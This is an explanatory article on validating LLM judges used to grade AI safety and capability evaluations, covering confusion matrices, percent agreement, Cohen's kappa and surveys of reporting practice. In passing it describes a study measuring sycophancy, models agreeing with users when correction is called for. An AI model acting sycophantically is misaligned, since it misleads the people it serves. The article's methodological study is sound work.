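# How the validation of LLM judges is reported in safety and capability evaluations

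## What it means to validate an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of another model. Researchers and AI developers use LLM judges to score tests of what a model can do, such as answering exam questions, and tests of how safely it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. The judge reads each output and returns a verdict. The researchers or developers then combine the verdicts into the score they publish in a research paper or in a model report, the document (often titled "system card") in which a developer describes a model's tests.

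An LLM judge can make the evaluated model look better than it is by missing failures, or worse by finding failures where there are none. To check for these errors, evaluators validate the judge by comparing its verdicts on a sample of outputs with more trustworthy ones, usually from people. They then publish a summary of how well the verdicts match. This summary is often a single number, and what readers can learn from it depends on the metric.

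### Why a model does the grading

Older ways of grading rely on fixed rules or on people. A program that compares an answer with the answer key is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it fails on trivial differences in wording. In an example from *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, one model writes "35" and another writes "the answer is 35", and string matching treats these as different answers. Open-ended outputs are even harder to grade this way, because no key could list every acceptable reply to a person who hints at self-harm.

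*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes human grading as the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, the best LLM judge scored student essays and biology answers about as close to the experts' scores as nonexpert human graders did, or closer. By a rough estimate, it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The accuracy result is tentative because the human grading was a pilot with three graders per task, but the difference in time and money is so large that even a sizeable error in the estimate would not erase it.

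Evaluations often use LLM judges because there are too many responses for people to grade. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models under 13 conditions for sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. This produced 598,584 responses to grade. Developers also have large numbers of outputs to grade for their model reports. OpenAI, for example, used "LLM-based grading models" to decide whether GPT-5's outputs broke the company's content policies.

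Dev and colleagues write that LLM judges favor their own writing, longer answers, and answers in a particular position. Anthropic adds that a model-based grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, and that it needs to be calibrated against human graders before anyone can rely on its accuracy.

### From a sample of outputs to a published number

The check in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) is fairly typical. This benchmark measures how often models make up software packages or functions. The researchers drew 138 responses from across the models and question types and labelled them by hand without looking at the judge's output. They compared the two sets of labels and reviewed every disagreement. They reported 94% agreement on the outcome and found that the judge detected 93% of the invented code.

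The human labels in such a check are the reference labels, which the researchers take as correct. The validation set consists of the outputs that have both a judge label and a reference label. Rechecking the disagreements probably removed some human errors here. But it could only raise the agreement, because nobody rechecked the cases where the human and the judge had made the same mistake.

Reference labels can come from rules instead of people. *KCSAT-ML* used rules to check its judge on questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of the runs that the rules could grade. However, the rules could extract an answer from only 74.1% of the runs on those questions. The agreement figure therefore excludes about a quarter of the runs, which presumably include much of the untidy wording that made a judge necessary.

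Human labels have a different weakness, which is that people disagree. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three authors labeled 299 responses, first independently and then again after discussing the conflicts, and the majority label became the reference. When all three gave the same final label, the judge matched it 93.3% of the time. When they split two to one, the judge matched the majority 78.6% of the time. A fourth person might have sided with the judge on some of the split responses counted as its errors.

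Validating a judge also means choosing which label to check. Some judges make several small decisions and combine them into a verdict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the small decisions could be right while the way they combine is wrong. It therefore validates the final labels, which it uses to compute its headline figures.

### Three kinds of verdict

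Many judges return a pass or a fail, for example on whether an answer is correct or a reply breaks a policy. Others give a grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that has the judge give a whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another of the guide's prompts, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This verdict is only a preference and doesn't establish whether either answer is good.

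Pass/fail verdicts are the easiest to check because the judge's label either matches the reference or does not. With grades, a count of exact matches treats small and large errors alike, so a judge that gives a 4 where the human gave a 5 counts as just as wrong as one that gives a 1. Researchers therefore report the average size of the gap between the judge's and the human's scores (the mean absolute error, which Dev and colleagues use), the direction of the gap, or a correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The direction can matter a good deal. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), human raters gave a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy an average of 1.240 out of 2 for correctness, while the LLM judge gave it 1.442.

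When a judge chooses the better of two answers, the natural measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a human choose the same one. This share depends on details such as whether the judge may declare a tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that rate search results, did not let the judge declare ties.

Researchers can convert some kinds of verdict into others. The search study collapsed its relevance grades, which ran from 0 to 3, into two classes to count hits and misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice between two answers as a yes-or-no question about whether a given model won. But agreement statistics for one kind of verdict cannot be calculated from those for another, so each has to be measured separately. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports both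 kinds for an audit of 50 answers from web-browsing agents. The judge matched the human on whether the answer was correct in 48 cases, and its partial-credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human scores by 0.075 on average.

Validation scores that look alike can measure different things. *CURE* (2025), a test of cultural understanding, reports 0.79 for its judge's correct-or-incorrect verdicts and between 0.72 and 0.81 for its graded ones. The 0.79 is a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) and the others are correlations, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

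### The four cells and what they yield

For pass/fail verdicts, validation starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each of the judge's labels occurs with each reference label. "Positive" here means a failure, meaning an output that is harmful, breaks a rule or is wrong.

| | Reference: failure | Reference: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
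| Judge: acceptable | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A false negative is a failure that the judge missed, and a false positive is an acceptable output that the judge flagged. The other basic quantities are all fractions computed from these four counts. The sycophancy judge of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a useful example because they reported all four: 131 true positives, 24 false positives, no false negatives and 144 true negatives, for a total (N) of 299.

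| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Sycophancy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true failures that the judge flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 131/131 = 100% |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes | TN / (TN + FP) | 144/168 = 85.7% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are true failures | TP / (TP + FP) | 131/155 = 84.5% |
| Base rate | True share of failures | (TP + FN) / N | 131/299 = 43.8% |
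| Judged failure rate | Share of outputs that the judge flags | (TP + FP) / N | 155/299 = 51.8% |
| Percent agreement | Share of outputs with matching labels | (TP + TN) / N | 275/299 = 92.0% |

Some papers call sensitivity "recall" and percent agreement "accuracy". The false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. These two are called class-conditional error rates because each is calculated from a single true class. The false negative rate uses only real failures, and the false positive rate uses only acceptable outputs.

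A reader can compute all six quantities for the validation set, where every output has a reference label. In the full evaluation, most outputs have only a judge label, so the base rate is unknown, and the paper or model report normally gives the judged failure rate.

### When "positive" means the opposite

Many papers count a correct or acceptable output as the positive. Lee and colleagues do this, so their sensitivity is specificity in the usage adopted here, and vice versa. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, describes the judge's main error as a "false positive", meaning that the judge accepted something the human graders had rejected. Here that is a false negative. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for bugs, a positive is a false alarm at one stage of grading and an accepted decision at the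 others. The paper prints every cell, so readers can work out which meaning applies.

A full confusion table makes it easy to switch the positive class from correct answers to wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, treats correct answers as positive and reports each cell as a percentage of all cases: 61.2 true positives, 0.9 false positives, 10.8 false negatives and 27.1 true negatives. If wrong answers are the positive class instead, the judge caught 27.1 of the 28.0 percentage points of wrong answers, a sensitivity of 0.97, and passed 61.2 of the 72.0 points of correct answers, a specificity of 0.85. The paper's false negatives become false positives, since they are correct answers that the judge marked wrong.

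Percent agreement is the same whether "correct" or "failure" is treated as the positive class. Precision can change, because the precision of "correct" verdicts and the precision of "failure" verdicts are different fractions. Converting one into the other requires the counts, or at least the base rate.

Headline scores in model reports also tend to count safe responses rather than failures. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking uses "not_unsafe", the share of the model's messages that do not violate OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "safe completion rate", and Anthropic gives "harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5. Subtracting such a score from 100% gives the judged failure rate, so a safe completion rate of 98% means a judged failure rate of 2%.

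### Two judges, 500 outputs

Suppose a model produces 500 outputs, and human graders label 50 as harmful and 450 as harmless. Two LLM judges then grade the same outputs. Judge A flags 30 of the harmful outputs and 5 of the harmless ones.

| Judge A | Harmful (reference) | Harmless (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Passed | 20 | 445 | 465 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

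Its sensitivity is 30/50, or 0.60, and its specificity is 445/450, or 0.989. Judge B flags 48 of the harmful outputs and 23 of the harmless ones.

| Judge B | Harmful (reference) | Harmless (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 23 | 71 |
| Passed | 2 | 427 | 429 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Judge A agrees with the human graders on 30 of the 50 positive outputs and 445 of the 450 negative ones. Judge B agrees with them on 48 of the positives and 427 of the negatives, so its sensitivity is 0.96 and its specificity is 0.949. Each judge matches the graders on 475 of the 500 outputs, a percent agreement of 95%.

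### The failure rate and the ranking

A validation can support trust in the ranking of models without supporting trust in the published failure rate, or the reverse. The sycophancy judge flagged 51.8% of the validation set, while the human majority flagged 43.8%, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise caution about their absolute rates. They put more weight on comparisons because the same judge, with the same instructions, graded every condition, and an error common to all conditions partly cancels. They also concede that the judge's errors might vary with the condition, in which case the errors would not cancel in this way.

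Lee and colleagues found that raw LLM verdicts can rank models differently from the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. Two published scores may also come from different judges. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones.

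## How often papers check their judges, and which numbers they give

Most papers that use an LLM judge do not report comparing it with people. In the largest survey so far, about 37% reported doing so. A much smaller survey of multilingual papers found 70%, but it used a looser definition of a check. Papers that report a check often give percent agreement, Cohen's kappa or a correlation. Nobody appears to have counted how many print a full confusion matrix.

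### How many papers compare the judge with people

The largest survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), covers natural language generation, which includes translation, summarization and dialogue. The researchers collected 14,171 papers from four computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG) between 2020 and 2025. Three language models read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether it used an LLM judge and whether people evaluated the outputs. A majority vote settled each answer, and a fourth model then checked the answers for the language-generation papers against the full text. The researchers dropped tasks that do not produce open-ended text, such as coding and mathematics, and kept the 30 most common of the rest, which left 3,334 papers.

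Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years, so judges are now more common than human raters. In total, 679 papers used a judge:

- 254 compared the judge with human judgments.
- 179 had human ratings as well but reported no comparison.
- 246 had no human evaluation.

In about three-quarters of the 179 papers, the judge and the human raters scored at least one of the same qualities. Many of those papers could probably have included a comparison based on data already collected.

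Yang and colleagues give four percentages for validation, and they are easy to confuse because the denominators differ.

| Published share | Papers in the denominator |
|---|---|
| 58.7% | The 433 that used both a judge and human evaluation |
| 37.4% | The 679 that used a judge |
| Under 8% | All 3,334, with or without a judge |
| 16% | All those from 2025, with or without a judge |

The first three shares all count the same 254 papers. The "under 8%" figure makes validation look rarer than it is, because most of the 3,334 papers had no judge to validate. The 16% figure for 2025 also understates validation, but by less, because 46% of that year's papers used a judge. About 35% of those papers validated it, which is close to the 37.4% for the whole period.

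Language models produced these counts, so the counts need validating too. Eleven researchers labeled 110 of the papers by hand and agreed with the models on whether a paper used a judge in 95.45% of cases. The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report imply that the models marked 31 of the 110 papers as using a judge, were right about 26, and missed none that did. The total of 679 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although the later filtering by task may have removed some of the mistakes.

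In a separate check, nine researchers read 90 papers to see whether each compared its judge with people. The extracting model had marked 72 of them as containing a comparison and 18 as containing none. The researchers found a comparison in 70 and agreed with the model on 88.9% of the papers, which implies that the model reported a comparison in six papers that had none and missed the comparison in four others. If it erred at the same rates across all 433 papers with both kinds of evaluation, about 273 papers validated their judge, or 40% of judge users. This correction is rough because it relies heavily on the 18 papers marked as having no comparison, and because pairs of researchers reading the same paper agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether it contained one.

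The 70% figure comes from *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), which searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. It found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judging, of which 49 also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages (those with little data for training models). Reading the 49 narrowed them to the 33 in which an LLM evaluated outputs. Of these, 23 (70%) compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no check.

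The difference from 37% probably comes more from the search method than from the languages. Papers that mention judging in the title or abstract are more likely to be studies of judges, which usually include a validation. Yang and colleagues searched full texts, so they also found papers that used a judge only as a tool.

The "at least one language" standard is also generous. One of the 23 papers introduced a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a check used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. Good results in English are weak evidence that a judge works in such languages. One of the surveyed papers found that judges agreed less with people on Bengali and Odia. Another found low consistency across 25 languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa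 (a form of kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.3.

Of the 33 papers, 15 also relied on one family of judge models, so they had no judge from another family to expose its mistakes. Ten of those 15 used only OpenAI's GPT models. Similarly, in medicine, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that 27 of 49 studies used GPT models as the only judge family. They warn that a judge from the same family as the evaluated model may lack the same knowledge, and will then pass errors that it cannot recognize.

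Thirteen of the 49 medical studies involved no human evaluators, so at most 36 (73.5%) can have checked the judge against people. Among those 36, the median number of evaluators was three. A few studies had far more, including HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, which involved 262 physicians.

### Which statistics they report

Studies report different statistics, even within one field. In their medical studies, Li, Akhtar and colleagues give agreement ranges of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. But for complex reasoning, HealthBench used an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity), while MedHELM, a set of medical tests, used an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between numerical scores). Readers therefore cannot tell from the ranges how much of the gap between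 tasks comes from the tasks and how much from the choice of statistic.

In a larger medical review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for work published between January 2023 and February 2026 and included 134 studies. They summarized three of the most widely reported statistics separately.

| Statistic | Studies summarized | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
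| Percent agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Each median describes at most 13 of the 134 studies. The medians may also make judges look better than they are, because authors whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish the result. The rows cannot be compared, because they cover different studies and tasks.

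The validation sets behind such figures vary greatly in size. An agreement of 0.89 came from 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays. The highest agreement, 0.96, came from 500 human-reviewed samples in a test of whether models follow medical guidelines. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* also found 96% agreement, but on 50 answers, which leaves much more room for chance. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 99%, compared with about 94% to 97% for 500 samples.

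The choice of reference label can matter more than the sample size. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues describe, the judge's agreement was 0.83 when it had to match any one of the experts, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Reporting only the first number would give a very different impression of the judge. Agreement also depends on the material being judged. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts in their original form and 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

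Low agreement between a judge and experts can also reflect disagreement among the experts. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of LLM judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

Papers also tend to put their most general result in the text and the details in tables. Yang and colleagues discovered this because their software lost most tables when it converted the papers from PDF. The model extracted an average of 4.31 validation results per paper, while people reading the same papers found 13.86. It often missed results for particular qualities but kept those for overall quality. Automated extraction is therefore a poor way to count which statistics papers use.

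The results on particular qualities come from 70 papers that people had read. The median correlation between judges and humans was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A paper that validates its judge only on overall quality has therefore shown little about whether the judge can grade fluency or coherence.

### Confusion matrices and error rates

No survey appears to count how many papers report a judge's confusion matrix or class-conditional error rates. Some medical studies do report such rates. Li, Li and colleagues list sensitivity, specificity and a "clinician-confirmed false negative rate" among the measures they found, but they give examples of these studies rather than a count.

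The nearest count comes from a related use of language models, deciding which articles belong in a systematic review. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers that tested models on this task, including their supplementary files. Seven (24%) gave the full confusion matrix, and four more gave enough information to rebuild it. Some of the papers came from informal searches, so the sample may not be representative. If anything, confusion matrices are likely to be rarer in papers on LLM judges, since they are a standard tool for ordinary classification tasks like screening.

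Madeyski and colleagues used the published matrices to recalculate the results of one of these papers. One model had classified 96.17% of the articles correctly but had rejected all 172 relevant ones. Its accuracy was high because it also rejected the other 4,324 articles, which were irrelevant.

Some papers do print the matrix for an LLM judge, including the sycophancy study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, *Beyond Case Law*, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). In the last of these, a judge grades the fields of references written by AI agents. A person relabeled 521 fields and agreed with the judge on 80.4%. The judge used three labels, and the matrix shows that its errors were mostly in one direction. It gave a stricter label to 44 fields that the person considered partial matches, and made the opposite error once. However, replacing the judge's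 labels with the human ones changed the overall accuracy on the sample by less than 0.2 percentage points.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of AI-written research summaries, prints matrices that compare its judges with the majority vote of human annotators. The judge that rates how important each piece of information is had similar false positive and false negative rates, both below 10%. These examples show that an ordinary paper has room for the full matrix, but not how often authors include it.

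### Versions, repeats and uncertainty

A validation applies to a particular judge model used in a particular way, so readers need to know which version of the judge graded the outputs and how much its verdicts vary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited how often papers give this information, but not how often they compare the judge with people. Anand randomly sampled 320 of 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026 and successfully coded 312, of which 227 used a judge to compare AI systems.

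| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of evaluation items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the answers | 15.9% |

The audit's text gives the number of papers as 227, but the caption of its table gives 92. The text is almost certainly right, because 91.2% corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 227 but not out of 92.

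A language model coded the papers and had to quote evidence from each one. Anand had already discarded two simpler pattern-matching programs because they could not distinguish repeated training runs from repeated evaluations. A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched on 88.0% of the entries.

The person and the model agreed most closely on repeats, which the person found in 16.7% of the 30 papers and the model in 20.0%. The figure for repeats may still be too high, because the model also counted papers that ran the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers. The figure for versions is much less certain. The person used a looser definition of an exact version and found one in 73% of the 30 papers, while the model found one in 53%, so the true share across the 227 papers could be well above 38.8%.

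The figure for answer order understates how often papers controlled for order when it was relevant. Order matters only when a judge sees two or more answers together, and in many of the 227 papers the judge graded one answer at a time. The effect of order can be large. In Anand's own experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

A published validation is harder to rely on when the paper omits the judge's version. A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to several versions, and a check of one may not hold for another. If the paper reports no repeat run, readers also cannot tell whether the judge would give the same verdicts again.

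### What the surveys cannot show

Surveys can count only the checks that papers report. Some authors test a judge while developing it and never publish the result. Others rely on earlier work. The Nepali paper, for example, cites research on GPT-4o's multilingual abilities. The true share of judges that have been checked is therefore higher than 37%, although an unpublished check is of little use to a reader. The counts also don't measure the quality of the checks, because a paper that compared 30 outputs counts the same as one that compared 3,000.

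The surveys contain little evidence about AI safety. Yang and colleagues found 47 dialogue papers, out of 679, that used a judge with explicit safety criteria. They also excluded coding, mathematics and instruction following, which are common subjects of capability tests. Only four of the 33 papers in the multilingual survey dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those reported no check of the judge. The other 29 papers reported checks more often, but four papers are too few to establish a rate. Developers' model reports mostly appear on company websites, outside the conference archives and medical databases that most of these researchers searched.

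## Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts percent agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Both measures describe a judge fairly well when failures and acceptable outputs are about equally common. When failures are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still have high percent agreement. Kappa can also be low in this case even if the judge makes few mistakes. Neither measure distinguishes missed failures from false alarms.

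### How MT-Bench set the convention

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to make percent agreement the usual way to compare an LLM judge with people. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions. LLM judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

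The LLM judges often favored whichever answer came first, so the researchers showed them each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, the researchers counted its vote as a tie.

They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, such as GPT-4 and a person, vote the same way on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it once with ties and once using only the votes that picked a winner. With three possible votes, random voting gives 33% agreement, and with two it gives 50%. These are the results for the first part of each question:

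| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

On the second part, GPT-4's figure was 66% with ties, against 67% for humans, and 85% without ties, against 82% for humans.

The well-known 85% figure leaves out many of the comparisons. Dropping ties cut the first-part votes from 1,343 to 859, and the dropped votes probably include many of the hardest comparisons. It also made a weaker judge look as good as a stronger one, since Claude-v1 agreed with people 54% of the time and GPT-4 66% when ties were included, but both scored 85% without them. In a separate test with very similar answers, Claude-v1 kept its choice after the order changed in only 23.8% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4. The 85% figure doesn't reflect this weakness, because such reversals are counted as ties and then dropped.

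Agreement also varied with the models being compared, from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

These judges are long out of date, but researchers still use the study as a model for validation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to score how well aligned a model's answers are, cites the study as "established" methodology. The check the paper describes compares its judge with a second LLM on 100 answers, not with people.

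### Why "as good as human agreement" became the usual claim

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had reached "the same level of agreement between humans". This was a natural standard for their task. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and there is no answer key, so 100% agreement is not a sensible target. If a judge matches people as often as they match each other, it seems a fair replacement for one of them. MedHELM likewise compares judge–clinician agreement with agreement among clinicians.

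However, the comparison favors the judge, as Zheng and colleagues explain. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3. A judge that always votes with the majority therefore tends to score higher than the human figure.

The researchers also compared each rater with the majority of human votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time on the first part, while individual people matched it 90% of the time. Including ties, GPT-4 matched it 67% of the time and people 81%. This comparison probably favors the people, since each person's vote seems to count toward the majority. The data therefore support the claim that GPT-4 was close to human agreement, but not that it was better.

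Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety", but they expect similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt. Even with a suitable prompt, the same percent agreement means something different when failures are rare.

### From balanced preferences to rare failures

If the order of two answers is random, people will prefer the first about half the time. A judge that always chose the first would therefore agree with people on about 50% of pairs, and 85% agreement is far above that.

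In a safety evaluation, most outputs may be acceptable. If 10% of outputs are failures, a judge that passes everything matches the reference labels 90% of the time. If 1% are failures, it matches them 99% of the time. An agreement of 85%, which was impressive in MT-Bench, is lower than this judge's agreement in both cases. With 10% failures, a judge could reach 85% by flagging one output in 16 at random.

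The reason is that percent agreement is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

percent agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

When failures have a base rate of 1%, specificity has 99% of the weight in percent agreement. A judge that misses every failure scores only one percentage point lower than a judge with the same specificity that catches them all.

### A judge with 102 matches out of 105

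*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether models write suitable code for predicting risks in areas such as child welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each response on five measures, including whether the model's explanation accurately described its code.

To validate the judge, one author graded 105 responses from five newer models. The author and the judge agreed on whether the explanation was accurate in 102 of the responses (97.1%). But the judge had labeled every explanation accurate, including the three that the author considered inaccurate.

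| | Reference: inaccurate | Reference: accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: inaccurate | 0 | 0 |
| Judge: accurate | 3 | 102 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0/3 (0%), its specificity is 102/102 (100%), and its kappa is zero. Readers could not tell from the 97.1% agreement alone that the judge missed all three positive cases.

Three failures are too few to show that the judge can never detect one. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from zero to about 71%. Zhang and Coston also tested it on 45 responses that they had chosen partly because they were hard to grade, and it found some inaccurate explanations among them. The 105 responses provide good evidence that the judge rarely raises false alarms about explanations, but very little evidence about whether it detects real problems.

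### How kappa corrects for chance

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to separate real agreement from agreement by chance. The formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the two raters had nothing in common except how often they use each label. For pass/fail labels, p_e is the sum of two products:

p_e = (share the judge flags × share of true failures) + (share the judge passes × share of acceptable outputs)

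The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. *Beyond kappa*, a paper on measuring diagnostic agreement, describes kappa as an attempt to measure how far the actual results are from those of two independent raters.

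The judge flagged none of the 105 explanations, and the author flagged three. The expected agreement is (0 × 3/105) + (1 × 102/105), or 102/105. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa's numerator is zero. Kappa's main advantage over percent agreement is that this happens with any judge that gives every output the same label, however high its percent agreement.

Kappa can also separate judges with equal percent agreement, such as Judges A and B, which graded the same 500 outputs, 10% of them harmful:

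| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement (p_o) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share flagged | 0.07 | 0.142 |
| Expected agreement (p_e) | 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.844 | 0.142 × 0.10 + 0.858 × 0.90 = 0.786 |
| Kappa | 0.106 / 0.156 = 0.68 | 0.164 / 0.214 = 0.77 |

Judge B scores higher, but the difference looks small for two judges of which one missed 20 harmful outputs and the other missed two. It disappears entirely if a paper describes the result in words. Many researchers use the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977):

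| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Both judges have "substantial" agreement with the human graders. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, but papers on LLM judges still rely on them. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on how well AI agents use software tools. The two judges that agreed most with each other gave the same label 89.4% of the time and had a kappa of 0.606, just above the paper's minimum of 0.6 for "substantial" agreement.

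### How kappa changes with the base rate

Kappa depends on how common failures are. The kappas of Judges A and B can therefore change when the outputs contain more or fewer failures, even if each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Base rate | Agreement, A | Agreement, B | Agreement if everything passes | Kappa, A | Kappa, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.4% | 95.4% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.91 |
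| 10% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Judge B's agreement with the graders goes from "almost perfect" to "substantial" to "fair", although the judge has not changed. The ranking of the judges also changes, with Judge B having the higher kappa at base rates of 50% and 10% and Judge A at 1%.

Among 10,000 outputs with 100 failures, Judge A catches 60 failures, misses 40, and raises 110 false alarms. Judge B catches 96, misses four, and raises 506 false alarms. Judge B's false alarms now greatly outnumber its correct flags, which lowers its kappa and explains the reversal. If the evaluation is meant to find dangerous outputs for people to review, Judge B may well be the better choice because it misses fewer failures, even though both percent agreement and kappa favor Judge A.

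A threshold such as "kappa of at least 0.8" therefore sets a different standard on each dataset. Zhang and Coston used this threshold for responses from an older set of models, and the judge met it in all 20 comparisons. One measure was whether a response acknowledged a particular statistical problem. For one group of older models, the judge and the author agreed on this in 82 of 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.813. For the newer models, they agreed in 95 of 105 cases, almost the same percentage, but kappa was only 0.530.

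Zhang and Coston attribute the low kappa to highly imbalanced labels. They kept the judge after also considering how common each label was and what kinds of errors the judge made. This was more sensible than applying the threshold mechanically, but kappa alone cannot show how much of the drop came from the labels and how much from the judge doing worse on newer responses.

Kappa is also unstable when it depends on a few failures. If the judge had caught one of the three inaccurate explanations instead of none, its kappa would have risen from 0 to 0.49. Kappa would have been 0.80 with two caught and 1 with all three. Catching all three would have raised percent agreement only from 97.1% to 100%.

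### The prevalence paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. If they had agreed on "yes" for 27 eyes and on "no" for 26, with the same number of disagreements, kappa would have been 0.77.

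Many statisticians consider the kappa of 0.18 unreasonably low for raters who agreed so often. But it also reflects how little evidence there was about failing eyes. Only eight eyes received a "no" from at least one examiner, and both examiners said "no" to just one of them. The examiners may have been good at recognizing eyes that should fail, but it is hard to tell from so few cases. The same is true of an LLM judge validated on a set with few failures.

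Moderate imbalance is enough to produce the paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for raters with fixed sensitivity and specificity, and finds that the paradox becomes evident once one label applies to more than 60% of cases. Because the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal, the paradox would also appear when failures make up less than 40% of cases. The failure rate in most safety evaluations is probably well below that.

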